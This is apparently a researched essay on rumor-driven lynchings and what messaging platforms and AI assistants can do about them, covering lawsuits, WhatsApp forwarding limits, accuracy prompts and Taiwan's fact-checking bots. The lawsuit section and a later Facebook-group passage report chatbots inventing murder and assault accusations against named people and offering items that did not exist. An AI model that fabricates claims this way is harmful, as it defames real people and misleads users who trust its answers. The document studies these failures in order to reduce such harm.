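### Lawsuits over false accusations

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it described him as the father of two boys found dead in a pond near Trondheim (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, ChatGPT also accused him of murdering them and trying to kill a third son. None of this happened. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate. The group wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model.

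The complaint was still pending 20 months later, according to noyb, and Ireland's regulator was handling it. OpenAI says the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT. The Decoder could not reproduce it with five chatbots and noted that noyb had published only a screenshot, so Holmen's earlier questions might have influenced the reply. That influence would help explain the error, but the answer would still be false.

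Meta has faced a similar accusation. Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* reports that Starbuck sued in April 2025 because Meta AI had repeatedly said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August without a court deciding whether Meta was responsible, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on bias in its AI. According to Mealey's *Filmmaker, Meta Dismiss Suit Claiming AI Falsely Parroted Jan. 6 Accusations* (2025), the two sides agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, so Starbuck can't bring the same claim again.

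In his later suit against Google, which is ongoing, he alleges that its AI invented sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions, and kept doing so after he complained to the company's lawyers. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She had to treat his allegations as true at that stage, so she made no finding against Google. She left the effect of Google's accuracy warnings for later, but held that ignored complaints could help show that the company knew what its AI was generating.

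OpenAI won the best-known American case. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it wrongly said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. According to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes, a Georgia court ruled against Walters in May 2025. Its reasons included that the journalist had not believed the answer and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor harm. Adams distinguished that ruling because it came after both sides had gathered evidence, and because Delaware law doesn't require anyone to have believed the statement.

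The author James Keene alleges that Google's AI summaries said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He filed an amended complaint in October 2026 after a federal judge let part of the case proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). A Munich court has gone further and temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. Techdirt reports that the court treated the AI summaries as Google's own words, unlike a list of links.

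A false answer about a village laborer could be riskier for a company than the Walters ruling suggests. His frightened neighbors are more likely to believe it than a skeptical journalist is, and the harm could be a beating. American public figures such as Starbuck also have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private person can usually win by proving negligence. But all of these cases concern something a model allegedly invented about a named person or company, not a statement that a photograph is old or that nobody has confirmed a kidnapping. They give a company good reason to decline to name suspects, but very little reason to refuse the rest of the question.

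A lawsuit comes too late for the accused. MacIsaac learned of the false summary only because people confronted him with it. A man accused in someone else's Incognito Chat may never hear of the accusation, in which case he can't send the kind of complaint that helped Starbuck.

### Signs that a crowd has formed

As a crowd gathers, the messages change to "we have caught him". Someone posts a meeting point, a picture of a man with his hands tied, or their live location. The assistant should treat a message as most worrying when it mentions an accused person, a place and something happening now.

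Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A live location may come from neighbors searching for the child, and "we have caught him" may be the caption of an old video. The assistant should still give the advice in its first reply, starting with "If this is happening now", instead of using that reply to ask whether it is. Even if only one such message in 100 came from a real crowd, the other 99 users would only have read a few unnecessary sentences.

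The reply should start with the danger to life, then tell the user to call the emergency services and move away. It should address whether the accusation is true last, because beating the accused man would be wrong even if he were guilty. The call is urgent. If the police had set out for Rainpada at 9:30 instead of just after eleven, they would have arrived at about 10:30, some 40 minutes before the crowd broke into the council office. The crowd had not yet grown into the thousands at 10:30, but a few officers might still have failed to stop it.

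To a bystander, the assistant could write:

> If this is happening now, these men could die. Please call 112 first and say where the crowd is, how many people it is holding and whether anyone is hurt. Stay where you can leave quickly. If you know someone the crowd would listen to, phone them next. Please don't post the location or the men's faces, because that could bring more people. If you've already filmed anything, keep it for the police. Nobody has confirmed the accusation, and the men need help whether or not it's true.

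The advice about filming is a compromise. Bystanders at Rainpada posted videos while the attack was still going on, but police in Lucknow found the attackers through a video.

Someone who writes "They've got him at the bus stand, I'm on my way" needs a different reply:

> Please don't go. A crowd can kill a man even if most people only meant to frighten him. Call 112 and tell them where he is. If you're already there, step back and take your friends with you. If he did take a child, he may be the only person who knows where the child is, so the family needs him alive and with the police. If he didn't, hurting him won't help find the child. So far, nobody has confirmed that he took anyone.

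This appeals to the user's wish to save the child. At Baruipur, the first suspect was the one who knew where the girl was. The reply includes "with the police" because a crowd might otherwise take the argument as a reason to interrogate the man themselves. It leaves out the threat of arrest because, in the experiment by Badrinathan and colleagues, hearing about arrests did not reduce support for the attackers.

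The accused may also have a phone:

> Get behind a locked door if you can, and call 112 now. Say that a crowd is accusing you of kidnapping, and give your exact location. If you can't speak, message someone you trust and ask them to call. If you can leave without the crowd seeing you, go to a police station or to people who will take you in. Don't go home if the crowd knows where you live. Please don't go out to explain yourself. When you're safe, I can help you write a statement and save the messages about you.

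The mob found Tanti at home, and showing an identity card did not help the charity worker in Rayagada. The assistant shouldn't ask whether the accusation is true, because its advice would be the same either way.

### When the police are an hour away

All three replies depend on police who come quickly and whom people are willing to call. The user should still call, since even a slow patrol may arrive before the violence is over, but the assistant also has to suggest other help in the meantime. At Rainpada, the available help was a council member with a room that locked. A teacher, doctor or shopkeeper who knows the accused might also persuade people to wait. The assistant should ask the user to choose the person rather than assume it should be the village head; in North Musi Rawas, for example, the head was sending the warnings.

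The assistant also shouldn't promise that the police will keep anyone safe. In Sorong, the mob seized the woman while police were taking her to the station. Someone from a group that the police mistreat may be afraid to call them. The assistant can suggest asking a lawyer, a local journalist or a rights organisation to call as well, so that officers know others are watching. It should not urge one person to confront a crowd. If several people have already decided to do so, it can suggest asking the crowd to wait for the police and getting the accused behind a door.

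### Could the company call the police?

Some AI companies already report users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them, and the company refers cases to the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police after it failed to report a user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Its systems had flagged the user's descriptions of gun violence in June 2025. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, and that the company banned the account but did not tell the police. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting them. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice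 president, said that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company makes a referral, and that it would report the same account today.

Anthropic makes referrals too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling the company's assistant, Claude, about her violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals in six weeks and criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for making them. A coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies on 3 December 2026 to do more to stop people planning shootings with their services, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Whether companies have a legal duty to warn anyone is still in dispute. Law360's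 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it had no such duty in a Florida case over a 2025 university shooting.

These policies suit a user who describes violence over weeks or months better than a crowd that forms in half an hour. Most people who ask about a kidnapping warning are worried and don't plan to hurt anyone. Suppose a million people ask about such warnings, 100 of them near a real crowd, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would produce 90 useful alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Human reviewers could remove most of the false alerts, but probably not within half an hour. If every alert went to the police, officers would visit the homes of people who only wanted to check a rumor, and their neighbors would soon stop asking the assistant about rumors.

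A much narrower rule is easier to defend. If a user writes that he and his friends are going to kill the man at the bus stand at six, he has stated his intention and identified the victim, place and time. A company that can read the message should have someone on duty who can call the local police within minutes.

Meta could do this when someone tags Meta AI or uses the ordinary assistant, but not in Incognito Chat or Side Chat, where it can't see the messages or a classifier's output. In those chats, the app on the user's phone could instead show a button when the assistant detects signs of a crowd. The button would call 112 and display the phone's coordinates for the user to read out. The user would decide whether to call, and Meta would learn nothing.

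## Slowing the forward

An emergency button helps only after somebody has noticed the crowd. WhatsApp's main response to the killings of 2018 applies much earlier, and to every user. It relies on *forwarding friction*, meaning any limit, label, delay or prompt that makes passing on a message slower or harder. The company can't read what people send, so its rules depend on how many times a message has been forwarded and treat a kidnapping warning the same as a birthday video.

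### From 256 chats to one

Until July 2018, a WhatsApp user could forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, according to MIT Technology Review, and the recipients couldn't tell it had been forwarded. On 10 July, WhatsApp added a "Forwarded" label, which the journalism institute Poynter (2018) reported it had been testing in India. Nine days later, the company announced in *More changes to forwarding* (2018) that people in India could forward to only five chats at once and would lose the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. India had 200 million of the app's 1.5 billion users at the time, according to Fortune (2018). Users elsewhere could still forward to 20 chats until 21 January 2019, when WhatsApp cut the limit to five worldwide, according to DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019).

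Later in 2019, WhatsApp added a double arrow to messages that users had forwarded more than five times. According to BuzzFeed News' *WhatsApp Is Now Letting Users Know When A Message Has Been Forwarded*, anyone about to forward such a message again would see a notice. On 7 April 2020, as forwarding rose during the pandemic, WhatsApp limited forwarding of these messages to one chat at a time.

WhatsApp followed with a search button on 3 August 2020. When a user taps the magnifying glass beside a heavily forwarded message, the phone's browser searches the web for the message's own wording, a habit that Aslett and colleagues warn against. PhoneArena's *Search the Web allows people to double check forwarded messages on WhatsApp* lists seven launch countries, not including India.

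In May 2022, WhatsApp added a rule about groups. The company set out its limits in a 2024 reply to Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, which had petitioned for stricter ones. Together with the explanation of the labels in WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*, they amount to this:

| Message | Label | Most chats at once |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the user | None | Five |
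| Forwarded at least once | "Forwarded" | Five, of which only one can be a group |
| Forwarded through a chain of five or more chats | "Forwarded many times", with a double arrow | One |

Meta still describes the "Forwarded many times" label on its page about the 2026 elections. The forwarding limit only restricts how many chats a user can send a message to at once, so a patient user can send the same message to one chat after another.

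In November 2026, WhatsApp began raising its maximum group size from 1,024 members to 1,500, according to Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Group Chat Limit Increased From 1,024 To 1,500 Members* (2026). A message forwarded to one full group can now reach more people than a message forwarded to five full groups could in 2019, when the maximum was 256 and five full groups held 1,280 people.

### What fell by 70%

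WhatsApp reports that total forwards fell by about 25% worldwide after the five-chat limit. About two weeks into the one-chat limit, the company announced that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). WhatsApp was still citing both figures to Mozilla in 2024.

The limit itself could account for much of the second drop. If people had been sending each of these messages to an average of 3.3 chats at a time, a limit of one would cut the number by 70% even if everybody pressed the forward button as often as before. The figure therefore doesn't show that users became more careful. WhatsApp also couldn't tell how many of the missing messages were false.

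Neither figure measures violence. The BBC's count of killings can't show whether they fell after the limits began, because it stops that same month, July 2018. Even if attacks fell afterward, the arrests and the newspaper coverage might explain it. Mozilla complained that outsiders can't judge the company's confidence in its limits without knowing how it defines success.

A better test would be possible because WhatsApp's limit applied only to people with recent versions of the app. A researcher could compare districts where most phones updated quickly with similar districts where few did, and count the attacks in each before and after the limit was introduced. Around Rainpada, where few phones had the latest version, a new rule might have taken many months to have any effect.

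### Why one group can stop a rumor

A small model shows why the limits might work. The number of new readers that each reader produces, on average, is:

share of readers who forward × groups each of them forwards to × new readers in each group

With invented figures, let 0.5% of readers forward a warning to five groups of 50 people who haven't seen it. Each reader then produces 0.005 × 5 × 50 = 1.25 new ones, and the audience grows by a quarter every round. With one group instead of five, each reader produces 0.25 new ones, and the message dies out. Any figure above 1 means growth. The table starts each case with 100 readers:

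| Share who forward | Groups | New readers per group | New readers per reader | Total readers after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 1.25 | About 4,260 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 50 | 0.25 | 133 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 50 | 1.25 | About 4,260 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 250 | 1.25 | About 4,260 |

The last two rows show how easily the benefit can disappear. A warning five times as alarming, or groups five times as large, will cancel the effect of the one-group limit. The effect will also be cancelled if each person who forwards the message repeats the step for four groups, which returns the figure to exactly 1.

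In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) accounted for the fact that real groups overlap. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections and mapped which groups shared members. The Indian network had 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. They then simulated a message spreading like an infection. A random user starts it, everyone in the groups that receive it is exposed, and each exposed person has a fixed chance of forwarding it to a limited number of other groups.

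A forwarding limit of five slowed the message at least tenfold compared with a limit of 256, and in some runs as much as a hundredfold. But a message that people were very keen to share still reached the whole connected network. In one run with the limit of five and delays copied from the Indian data, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes. Meta also acknowledges in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that information, good and bad, can go viral despite the limits.

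That run may exaggerate the danger. It assumed a 10% chance of sharing, compared with 0.5% in the small model. Melo and colleagues also noticed more automated, spam-like posting in India than in the other two countries. The study came before the one-chat and one-group rules, so it can't show how well they work. People may also behave differently in groups where strangers discuss politics than in family groups.

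The value of a delay depends on how people use the extra time. If a rumor would normally cross a state in 12 hours, slowing it tenfold gives fact-checkers five days, and Shahi and Hale found that they need about three days on average. But a rumor that would normally take three hours would still cross the state in 30 hours, before the average fact-check is ready.

### Why one group can be enough

A rumor can be dangerous in a village even if it stops spreading in the app. Suppose someone posts the white-van warning in a village group of 50 members under the strict limit, with each reader leading to an average of 0.25 new readers. The message dies out after reaching about 67 people. The limit has worked by the model's standards, but the 50 people in the group will talk to their neighbors, as people did around Rainpada, and forwarding limits don't apply to conversation.

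The most dangerous message may be a new one. If somebody at the bus stand types "the men are here, by the tea stall", the message carries no "forwarded" label, and the sender can post it to five groups at once. A strict forwarding limit in May 2018 might have reduced the number of villages around Rainpada that received the Syrian photograph, but it could have done very little on the morning of the killings.

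People can also avoid the limits. They don't cover copied and pasted text, according to 9to5Google's *WhatsApp to begin limiting message forwarding to 5 individuals or groups*. Fact-checkers in Brazil also told Poynter (2018) that people were saving images and videos to their phones and sending them as originals, which removed the label.

Missing forwarding labels seem to be common. *Don't Break the Chain*, a study of about 10 million messages in 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, found that 59% of the duplicated content that should have been labeled "Forwarded many times" was not. Those groups probably contain more determined campaigners than a family group does, but a frightened parent can also copy a message instead of forwarding it. An assistant should therefore treat the label as informative only when it is present, since an unlabeled message may be just as old as a labeled one.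 A message with the double arrow has passed through at least five chats, so whoever sent it is very unlikely to have seen the kidnapping it describes.

### Prompts, pauses and "unverified" labels

Forwarding limits reduce how many chats a person can send a message to, while prompts try to change whether the person sends it at all. Engadget's *Mozilla urges WhatsApp to combat misinformation ahead of global elections* describes two prompts that Mozilla asked WhatsApp to add in 2024. One was a new label, "Highly forwarded: please verify", and the other was a step asking users to "pause and reflect" before forwarding.

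WhatsApp refused to add the pause because it would mostly interfere with harmless messages. It also defended its plain label. It told Mozilla that it had tested several styles in various countries and that more complex wording could work less well, particularly where many people read poorly. It has not published those tests.

Researchers have tested similar ideas on news headlines. An *accuracy prompt* gets people to think about truth before they decide what to share, for instance by asking them to rate one unrelated headline. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments by their own group with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10% compared with no prompt.

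In *How accurate are accuracy-nudge interventions?*, an independent replication, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated one of the original experiments with 701 people and found no effect. After adding 882 more, they found a small effect (p = 0.017), weaker than the original. Arechar and colleagues (2023), a team that included Pennycook and Rand, tested accuracy nudges on 34,286 people in 16 countries, including India, and found a generally positive effect on the quality of what people were willing to share.

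Fazio (2020) asked some of 501 participants to explain how they knew a headline was true or false before they decided whether to share it. This pause made them less willing to share false headlines and didn't affect their willingness to share true ones. It worked less well on headlines they had already seen during the experiment, so it may do less to slow a rumor that has been going around for weeks.

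All four of these studies measured intentions, but TikTok has reported a change in behavior. In 2021, it put a notice on videos that fact-checkers had been unable to verify and asked viewers who tried to share one whether they were sure. The company says shares fell by 24%. The test combined a label with a pause, so it can't show which of them caused the drop.

Even the smaller effect could matter, because it applies again in every round. In the model with five groups, a 10% drop in sharing lowers the number of new readers per reader from 1.25 to 1.125. The warning still reaches more new people each round, but after ten rounds it has reached about 2,120 people instead of 4,260. A 24% drop lowers the figure to 0.95, and the warning slowly dies out.

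TikTok could choose which videos to label because it can see them. WhatsApp can't read messages in an encrypted chat, so a pause there would interrupt every forward, and people would soon tap through it without reading. But an assistant can limit its prompt to the message the user has just shared and asked about.

### What an assistant can add

Suppose the assistant has answered the Nashik user's question about the white-van warning. It can then add a short correction for the user to send back, a suggestion to wait before forwarding, or a question about the source.

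The correction is most useful when a fact-check already exists. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, found that false content kept circulating in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India after well-known fact-checkers had debunked it. They propose that WhatsApp flag such content without weakening its encryption. Until it does, a fact-check reaches a private group only if a member shares it. The assistant should put its draft correction in the message box as a new message from the user, with a link to the source. A forwarded fact-check would carry the same label as the rumor, and the user could send it to only one group at a time.

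If nothing is settled yet, the assistant can suggest waiting:

> Could you hold off on sending this to other groups until you've spoken to the school or someone at the bus stand? The photo shows the wrong men, and a forwarded message is hard to take back. If you ask me again after noon, I can check whether anything has changed.

The suggestion includes a time and something to do in the meantime. A user who hears only "please don't share this" may feel that the assistant is asking him to keep quiet about a child in danger.

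The third option is to ask the person who sent the warning, "Did you see this yourself, or did someone send it to you?" If the sender's cousin was at the bus stand, the user knows whom to phone. If the sender got it from another group, the user learns that nobody in the conversation has seen anything. WhatsApp's help page recommends telling a sender that the information is wrong, which a user can't honestly do while the facts are unknown.

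With all of these additions, a user who disagrees with the assistant can still forward the warning. The app could instead disable the forward button after an unfavorable verdict. Melo and colleagues suggest something similar, a temporary quarantine for suspect users and content, especially during elections. That may suit a professional campaign spreading a known fake. For a local accusation, it would give a lot of power to an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and a mistake could silence the only witness to a real kidnapping. People who wanted to forward a warning would also learn not to check it first, and they could get around the block by copying the text.

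Voluntary suggestions will probably do little to slow a rumor across a whole region. In the model with five groups, the warning stops growing only if at least one in five of the people who would have forwarded it decide not to. If one in ten of them asks the assistant and half of those change their minds, forwarding falls by 5%, and each reader still produces about 1.19 new ones. One person's decision matters much more inside a single group. If the only person who would have forwarded the warning to the group decides not to, it never arrives. If it has already arrived, everyone who opens the chat can see a correction posted there.

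### When the warning is true

Friction slows true messages too. WhatsApp accepts that many of its limits affect harmless messages. The missing-child alert about Asha would reach as many readers as the rumor, about 4,260 after ten rounds with five groups and 133 with one.

The loss is smaller than it appears from those figures if the 133 include people likely to find the missing child. A girl who disappeared near Station Road an hour ago is probably still close by, and the parents at her school are more likely to find her than thousands of strangers across the state. Since the alert is a new message, its author can send it to five groups at once. The assistant can suggest choosing groups with members nearby, such as shopkeepers and rickshaw drivers. It can also add a line asking people to check with the family before forwarding the alert later, because a frightening message may keep circulating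 long after the girl is home.

Forwarding limits reduce the reach of corrections less than that of rumors because few people forward corrections. If 0.2% of readers forward a correction, each reader produces on average 0.5 new readers when the limit is five groups and 0.1 when it is one. A correction that starts with 100 readers eventually reaches about 200 people under the five-group limit and 111 under the one-group limit, while the rumor's reach falls from more than 4,000 to 133. The stricter limit helps the correction keep up with the rumor, provided that the correction starts in the groups that have already seen it.

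A suggestion to wait can do more harm than a limit on forwarding, because it may persuade the user to send nothing at all. The assistant should apply it only to the parts of the message that can safely wait. The old photograph can wait indefinitely, and the claim that someone took a child can wait until the user has phoned the school. A call to the police about a child who may be missing shouldn't wait, and neither should the question "Does anyone know whose child it is?" If the user saw a man pull a child into a van, the assistant should drop the suggestion and help the user report it to the police.

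## Speaking in the chat without being asked

A suggestion to wait before forwarding reaches only the person who asked the assistant about the message. In a village group of 50, that could be one member or nobody. Designers who want to reach the others have three options. The assistant can add a warning when someone brings it the message for another reason, such as a translation. It can post a correction to the whole chat. Or the phone can compare pictures with a list of known fakes and show a notice without the assistant.

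### A warning along with the translation

Suppose the Nashik user never asks whether the white-van warning is true. He pastes it into Meta AI and asks for a Marathi version to send to his mother. He has already given the assistant the whole message, so it needs no further access to anyone's chats to add a warning, and only he will see it. Below the translation, it could write:

> Before you send this, you should know that the photo comes from a March 2024 car advertisement in Brazil (link), so it can't show who did anything in Nashik today. I haven't found anything that confirms or rules out that a child is missing. Would you like me to add a line about the photo to the Marathi text?

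The assistant ends with a question because he will probably copy only the translation. It shouldn't add the line without his agreement. If he finds it has changed his words, he will have good reason to distrust its next translation. It shouldn't withhold the translation either, since his mother may know whose child it is.

Other tasks carry a similar risk. WABetaInfo lists chat summaries and Writing Help among the features that run on Private Processing. Writing Help could turn a panicky warning into something that reads like a police notice. A summary of unread messages could shorten "Ravi's cousin heard that two men took a child" to "Two men took a child," which removes the only sign of doubt, so summaries should keep the source of a claim.

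If an assistant attached warnings to everything, people would soon learn to skip them. It can limit warnings to messages that accuse a real person or group, or that urge readers to act against somebody, and give each warning once. For example, a novelist who wants help with a kidnapping scene doesn't need a fact-check.

This option has few drawbacks, but it does nothing for members who read the warning in the group and never open the assistant.

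### Cofacts and Auntie Meiyu

Programmers in Taiwan tried to reach those members years before Meta AI existed. Most people there use LINE. Nieman Lab's *The volunteer-supported Cofacts is fact-checking them in the open* reports that messages on LINE are easy to forward and hard to rebut, especially in family groups.

Cofacts, which went online in March 2017, mainly answers people who ask. It grew out of g0v, a Taiwanese community of civic-minded programmers. *Checking Facts by a Bot* (Lee, Boyer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a chatbot combined with a database of replies that volunteers write. A user forwards a suspicious message to the bot, picks the match from a list of the most similar messages in the database, and reads the volunteers' replies, which link to sources. The founders had first tried connecting the bot to Google Search, but it returned even more unreliable information.

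*Checking Facts by a Bot* gives an example of a near match going wrong. The message was a warning about marijuana in food sold in California, but the closest entry in the database and the answer were both about Canada. Since users choose the entry themselves, they at least have a chance to notice such a difference.

By the end of April 2021, almost 180,000 people had sent Cofacts 734,938 messages, or about four each over four years. LINE had 21 million users in Taiwan, so fewer than one in 100 had ever sent it a message.

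Carol Hsu, a Taiwanese programmer living abroad, wanted a bot that didn't wait for questions. One day in late 2018, she found about 2,000 messages in her family's LINE group, and roughly 40% looked fake to her, according to PTS's *Programmer Makes App to Verify Validity of Information*, a report from Taiwan's public television. She built a bot overnight and called it Auntie Meiyu. She gave it the character of a neighborhood aunt so that people in their forties and older would accept it. After a member adds it to a group, it works like this:

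1. The bot's server receives a copy of each message that members send.
2. The server searches the Cofacts database for similar messages.
3. It compares their full text with the new message and chooses the closest, which must be about 80% alike, according to an entry on Cofacts.
4. The bot posts the volunteers' answer in the group. If no entry is close enough, it stays silent.

PTS reported that the bot had more than 120,000 users after about three months. Hsu later told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that 300,000 people had added it, and that it gave about 800,000 replies on an ordinary day and 1.2 million on the busiest. These figures may include messages that the bot checked without posting anything, since 800,000 replies would be nearly three a day for each person who had added it. If they count only replies, the bot answered more messages in a day than Cofacts received in four years. The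 server cost Hsu about 1,200 New Taiwan dollars (roughly US$40) a month.

Neither service appears to have published an accuracy rate. The 80% rule measures how similar two messages are, not whether the answer is right. If someone changes "Station Road" to "Market Road" in the 33-word white-van warning, 32 words stay the same, so the new warning is 97% identical to the old one by that count. A bot using Hsu's rule could post the old verdict, "false", under a warning about a child who had disappeared an hour earlier. Nobody in the group would have seen the two messages side by side first, as a Cofacts user does.

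The volunteers' answers could also be wrong. Cofacts does not screen its volunteers or review what they write, though users can rate each answer. About 1,500 people had registered as volunteers by 2021, but only a few dozen worked regularly.

### How families took it

Younger relatives liked the bot mainly because it spared them from contradicting their elders themselves. One Cofacts volunteer, quoted in *Checking Facts by a Bot*, said that when correcting their parents, "I only need to forward what the bot says." A representative of Gogolook, which has helped run Auntie Meiyu since 2020, told a fact-checking forum that having the bot in the group avoids the embarrassment of correcting family members. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s Fact-Checking Ecosystem Makes Impression on International Experts* (2023), which reports the remark, describes Auntie Meiyu as reportedly Taiwan's most widely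 used chatbot of this kind.

*Checking Facts by a Bot* is less favorable. Older people often forward a health warning to show that they care about the recipient, and a reply that only corrects the facts ignores this. The ethnography also describes people using Cofacts in family arguments about politics to support their existing side. It doesn't measure whether people believed or forwarded fewer rumors afterward, and no other published study of the two bots appears to either.

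Some users came to see the bots as spies. One message claimed that Audrey Tang, then a government minister, had created Auntie Meiyu to monitor people's chats. In a reply carried on Cofacts, Hsu said that only a group's members could invite the bot, that they could remove it at any time, and that it kept no records. In June 2021, another message told people to get rid of five "fake friends", including Auntie Meiyu and Cofacts. By April 2022, the list had grown to seven and included the Taiwan FactCheck Center.

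The accusation about Tang was false, but the bot did receive the group's messages. A security expert told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that a bot's operator could store them, given enough space. Hsu said that LINE gave her no personal data, but *Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LINE bots can see who sent each message, profile pictures and the full list of members. By "personal data", Hsu may have meant real names and phone numbers, or LINE's rules may have changed.

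Cofacts also has a bot that can join groups, and its designers were more cautious. The Taiwan FactCheck Center reported in 2021 that the bot compares messages only with entries about scams and health. Anyone uncomfortable with a bot in the group could message it privately instead. Because the Taiwanese experience is mostly with health claims and scams, it offers little evidence on how a bot would handle an accusation against two men at a bus stand.

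### When a language model fills the silence

Auntie Meiyu could post only answers that volunteers had written, so it couldn't respond to a new rumor, whereas a language model can generate a response to any rumor. For example, a 2026 Cofacts entry that no volunteer had answered has an automated AI analysis, with a note that the message doesn't identify its source and advice to check with the company concerned. The advice is sensible and clearly labelled as preliminary, and only people who visit the page see it. The same advice would be more of a nuisance if a bot posted it under every unverified message in a family group.

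Meta tried a version of this on Facebook. In 2024, its assistant could answer a question posted in some groups if nobody replied within an hour. AIhub's *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities* (2024) describes a group near Boston where people gave away things they no longer needed. The assistant offered a user there two items that didn't exist, a "gently used" camera and an air conditioner that it said it had never ended up using.

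An assistant should never answer a question that asks what people in the group have witnessed. Suppose someone in a village group asks, "Has anyone seen the two men with the white van?" and nobody replies for an hour. The silence is useful evidence, since it may mean that none of the 50 members has seen them. If the assistant invented an answer, such as "Yes, they were by the tea stall," it would destroy that evidence and give a crowd a place to look for the men.

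### Fingerprints on the phone

With the third option, neither an assistant nor a server reads the chat. Reis and colleagues proposed it for images that fact-checkers have already debunked. A program reduces each picture to a *perceptual hash*, a string of bits that changes little if someone crops the picture slightly or adds a few words. The researchers used a method called PDQ, which Facebook also uses and which produces 256 bits. The system would work as follows:

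1. WhatsApp collects the fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have found to be misleading.
2. It sends the list to every phone with the app and updates it periodically.
3. When a user is about to send a picture, the phone computes its fingerprint and compares it with the list.
4. If there is a match, the phone shows a warning. It could also refuse to send the picture.
5. The phone encrypts the picture and sends it as usual.
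6. The recipient's phone decrypts the picture, repeats the comparison and shows its own label, with information about who checked it.

WhatsApp learns nothing about the match in the basic design. The second comparison lets a recipient get the label even if the sender has an old version of the app. A list of 100,000 256-bit fingerprints, at 32 bytes each, would take up only about 3.2 megabytes. Reis and colleagues suggest compressing the list further with a Bloom filter, but an ordinary Bloom filter finds only exact matches, so it would miss many of the slightly altered copies that perceptual hashes are designed to catch.

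To estimate how much this could achieve, the researchers collected images from public political groups in Brazil during the 2018 election and in India during the 2019 election. They counted how often people shared images that fact-checkers had debunked, before and after each fact-check.

| | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 414 | 4,250 |
| All images posted | 34,109 | About 810,000 |
| Different debunked images found | 135 | 205 |
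| Shares of those images | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Shares after the fact-check | 40.7% | 82.2% |

One Indian image accounted for 1,089 of the later shares, and without it the Indian figure falls to 71.7%. Even that is an upper limit on what the system could have stopped directly, because it assumes that every phone has the new fingerprint as soon as the fact-check appears and that nobody ignores the warning. If warnings reduced sharing by 24%, as TikTok reported for its notice on unverified videos, the system would have prevented about a fifth of the Indian shares, plus whatever those shares would have led to.

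Shares of the debunked images also made up only about 0.4% of all images posted in the Indian groups. There must have been other false images that no fact-checker had looked at, or that Reis and colleagues couldn't match because fact-checkers often publish an altered copy. The 82.2% is a share of known fakes, so it can't be used to work out how much of all the misinformation the phone would catch.

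WhatsApp users were sending 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. At that volume, even a matcher that wrongly flagged only one image in a million would produce 4,500 false labels a day.

A correct match could also mislead, because the fingerprint covers the picture but not the caption. A Syrian who posted the photograph from Ghouta on the anniversary of the attack would get the same label as someone who used it to warn of kidnappers in Maharashtra. The label "This photo was taken in Syria in 2013" would be accurate in both cases, while "False" would insult the Syrian user and give the other very little information.

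A new local accusation would not match anything on the list. Somebody has to debunk a picture before its fingerprint can be added, and Shahi and Hale found that fact-checkers generally need days for a new claim. A new photograph of two strangers has no earlier fingerprint, and a text message such as "the men are here, by the tea stall" has no picture to check. Even the white-van photograph would pass unnoticed unless a fact-checker had already debunked it. If a user asks an assistant about that photograph, the assistant can at least search for the original advertisement.

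### The people outside the chat

The best argument for speaking unasked is that the person in danger usually isn't in the group. The five men at Rainpada couldn't correct a message they had never seen. The members had little to lose by passing it on, and if it was false, strangers would be harmed. If the assistant waits for a question, those strangers' safety depends on whether someone who doesn't know them is curious enough to ask, and in Taiwan fewer than one LINE user in 100 had ever sent Cofacts a question.

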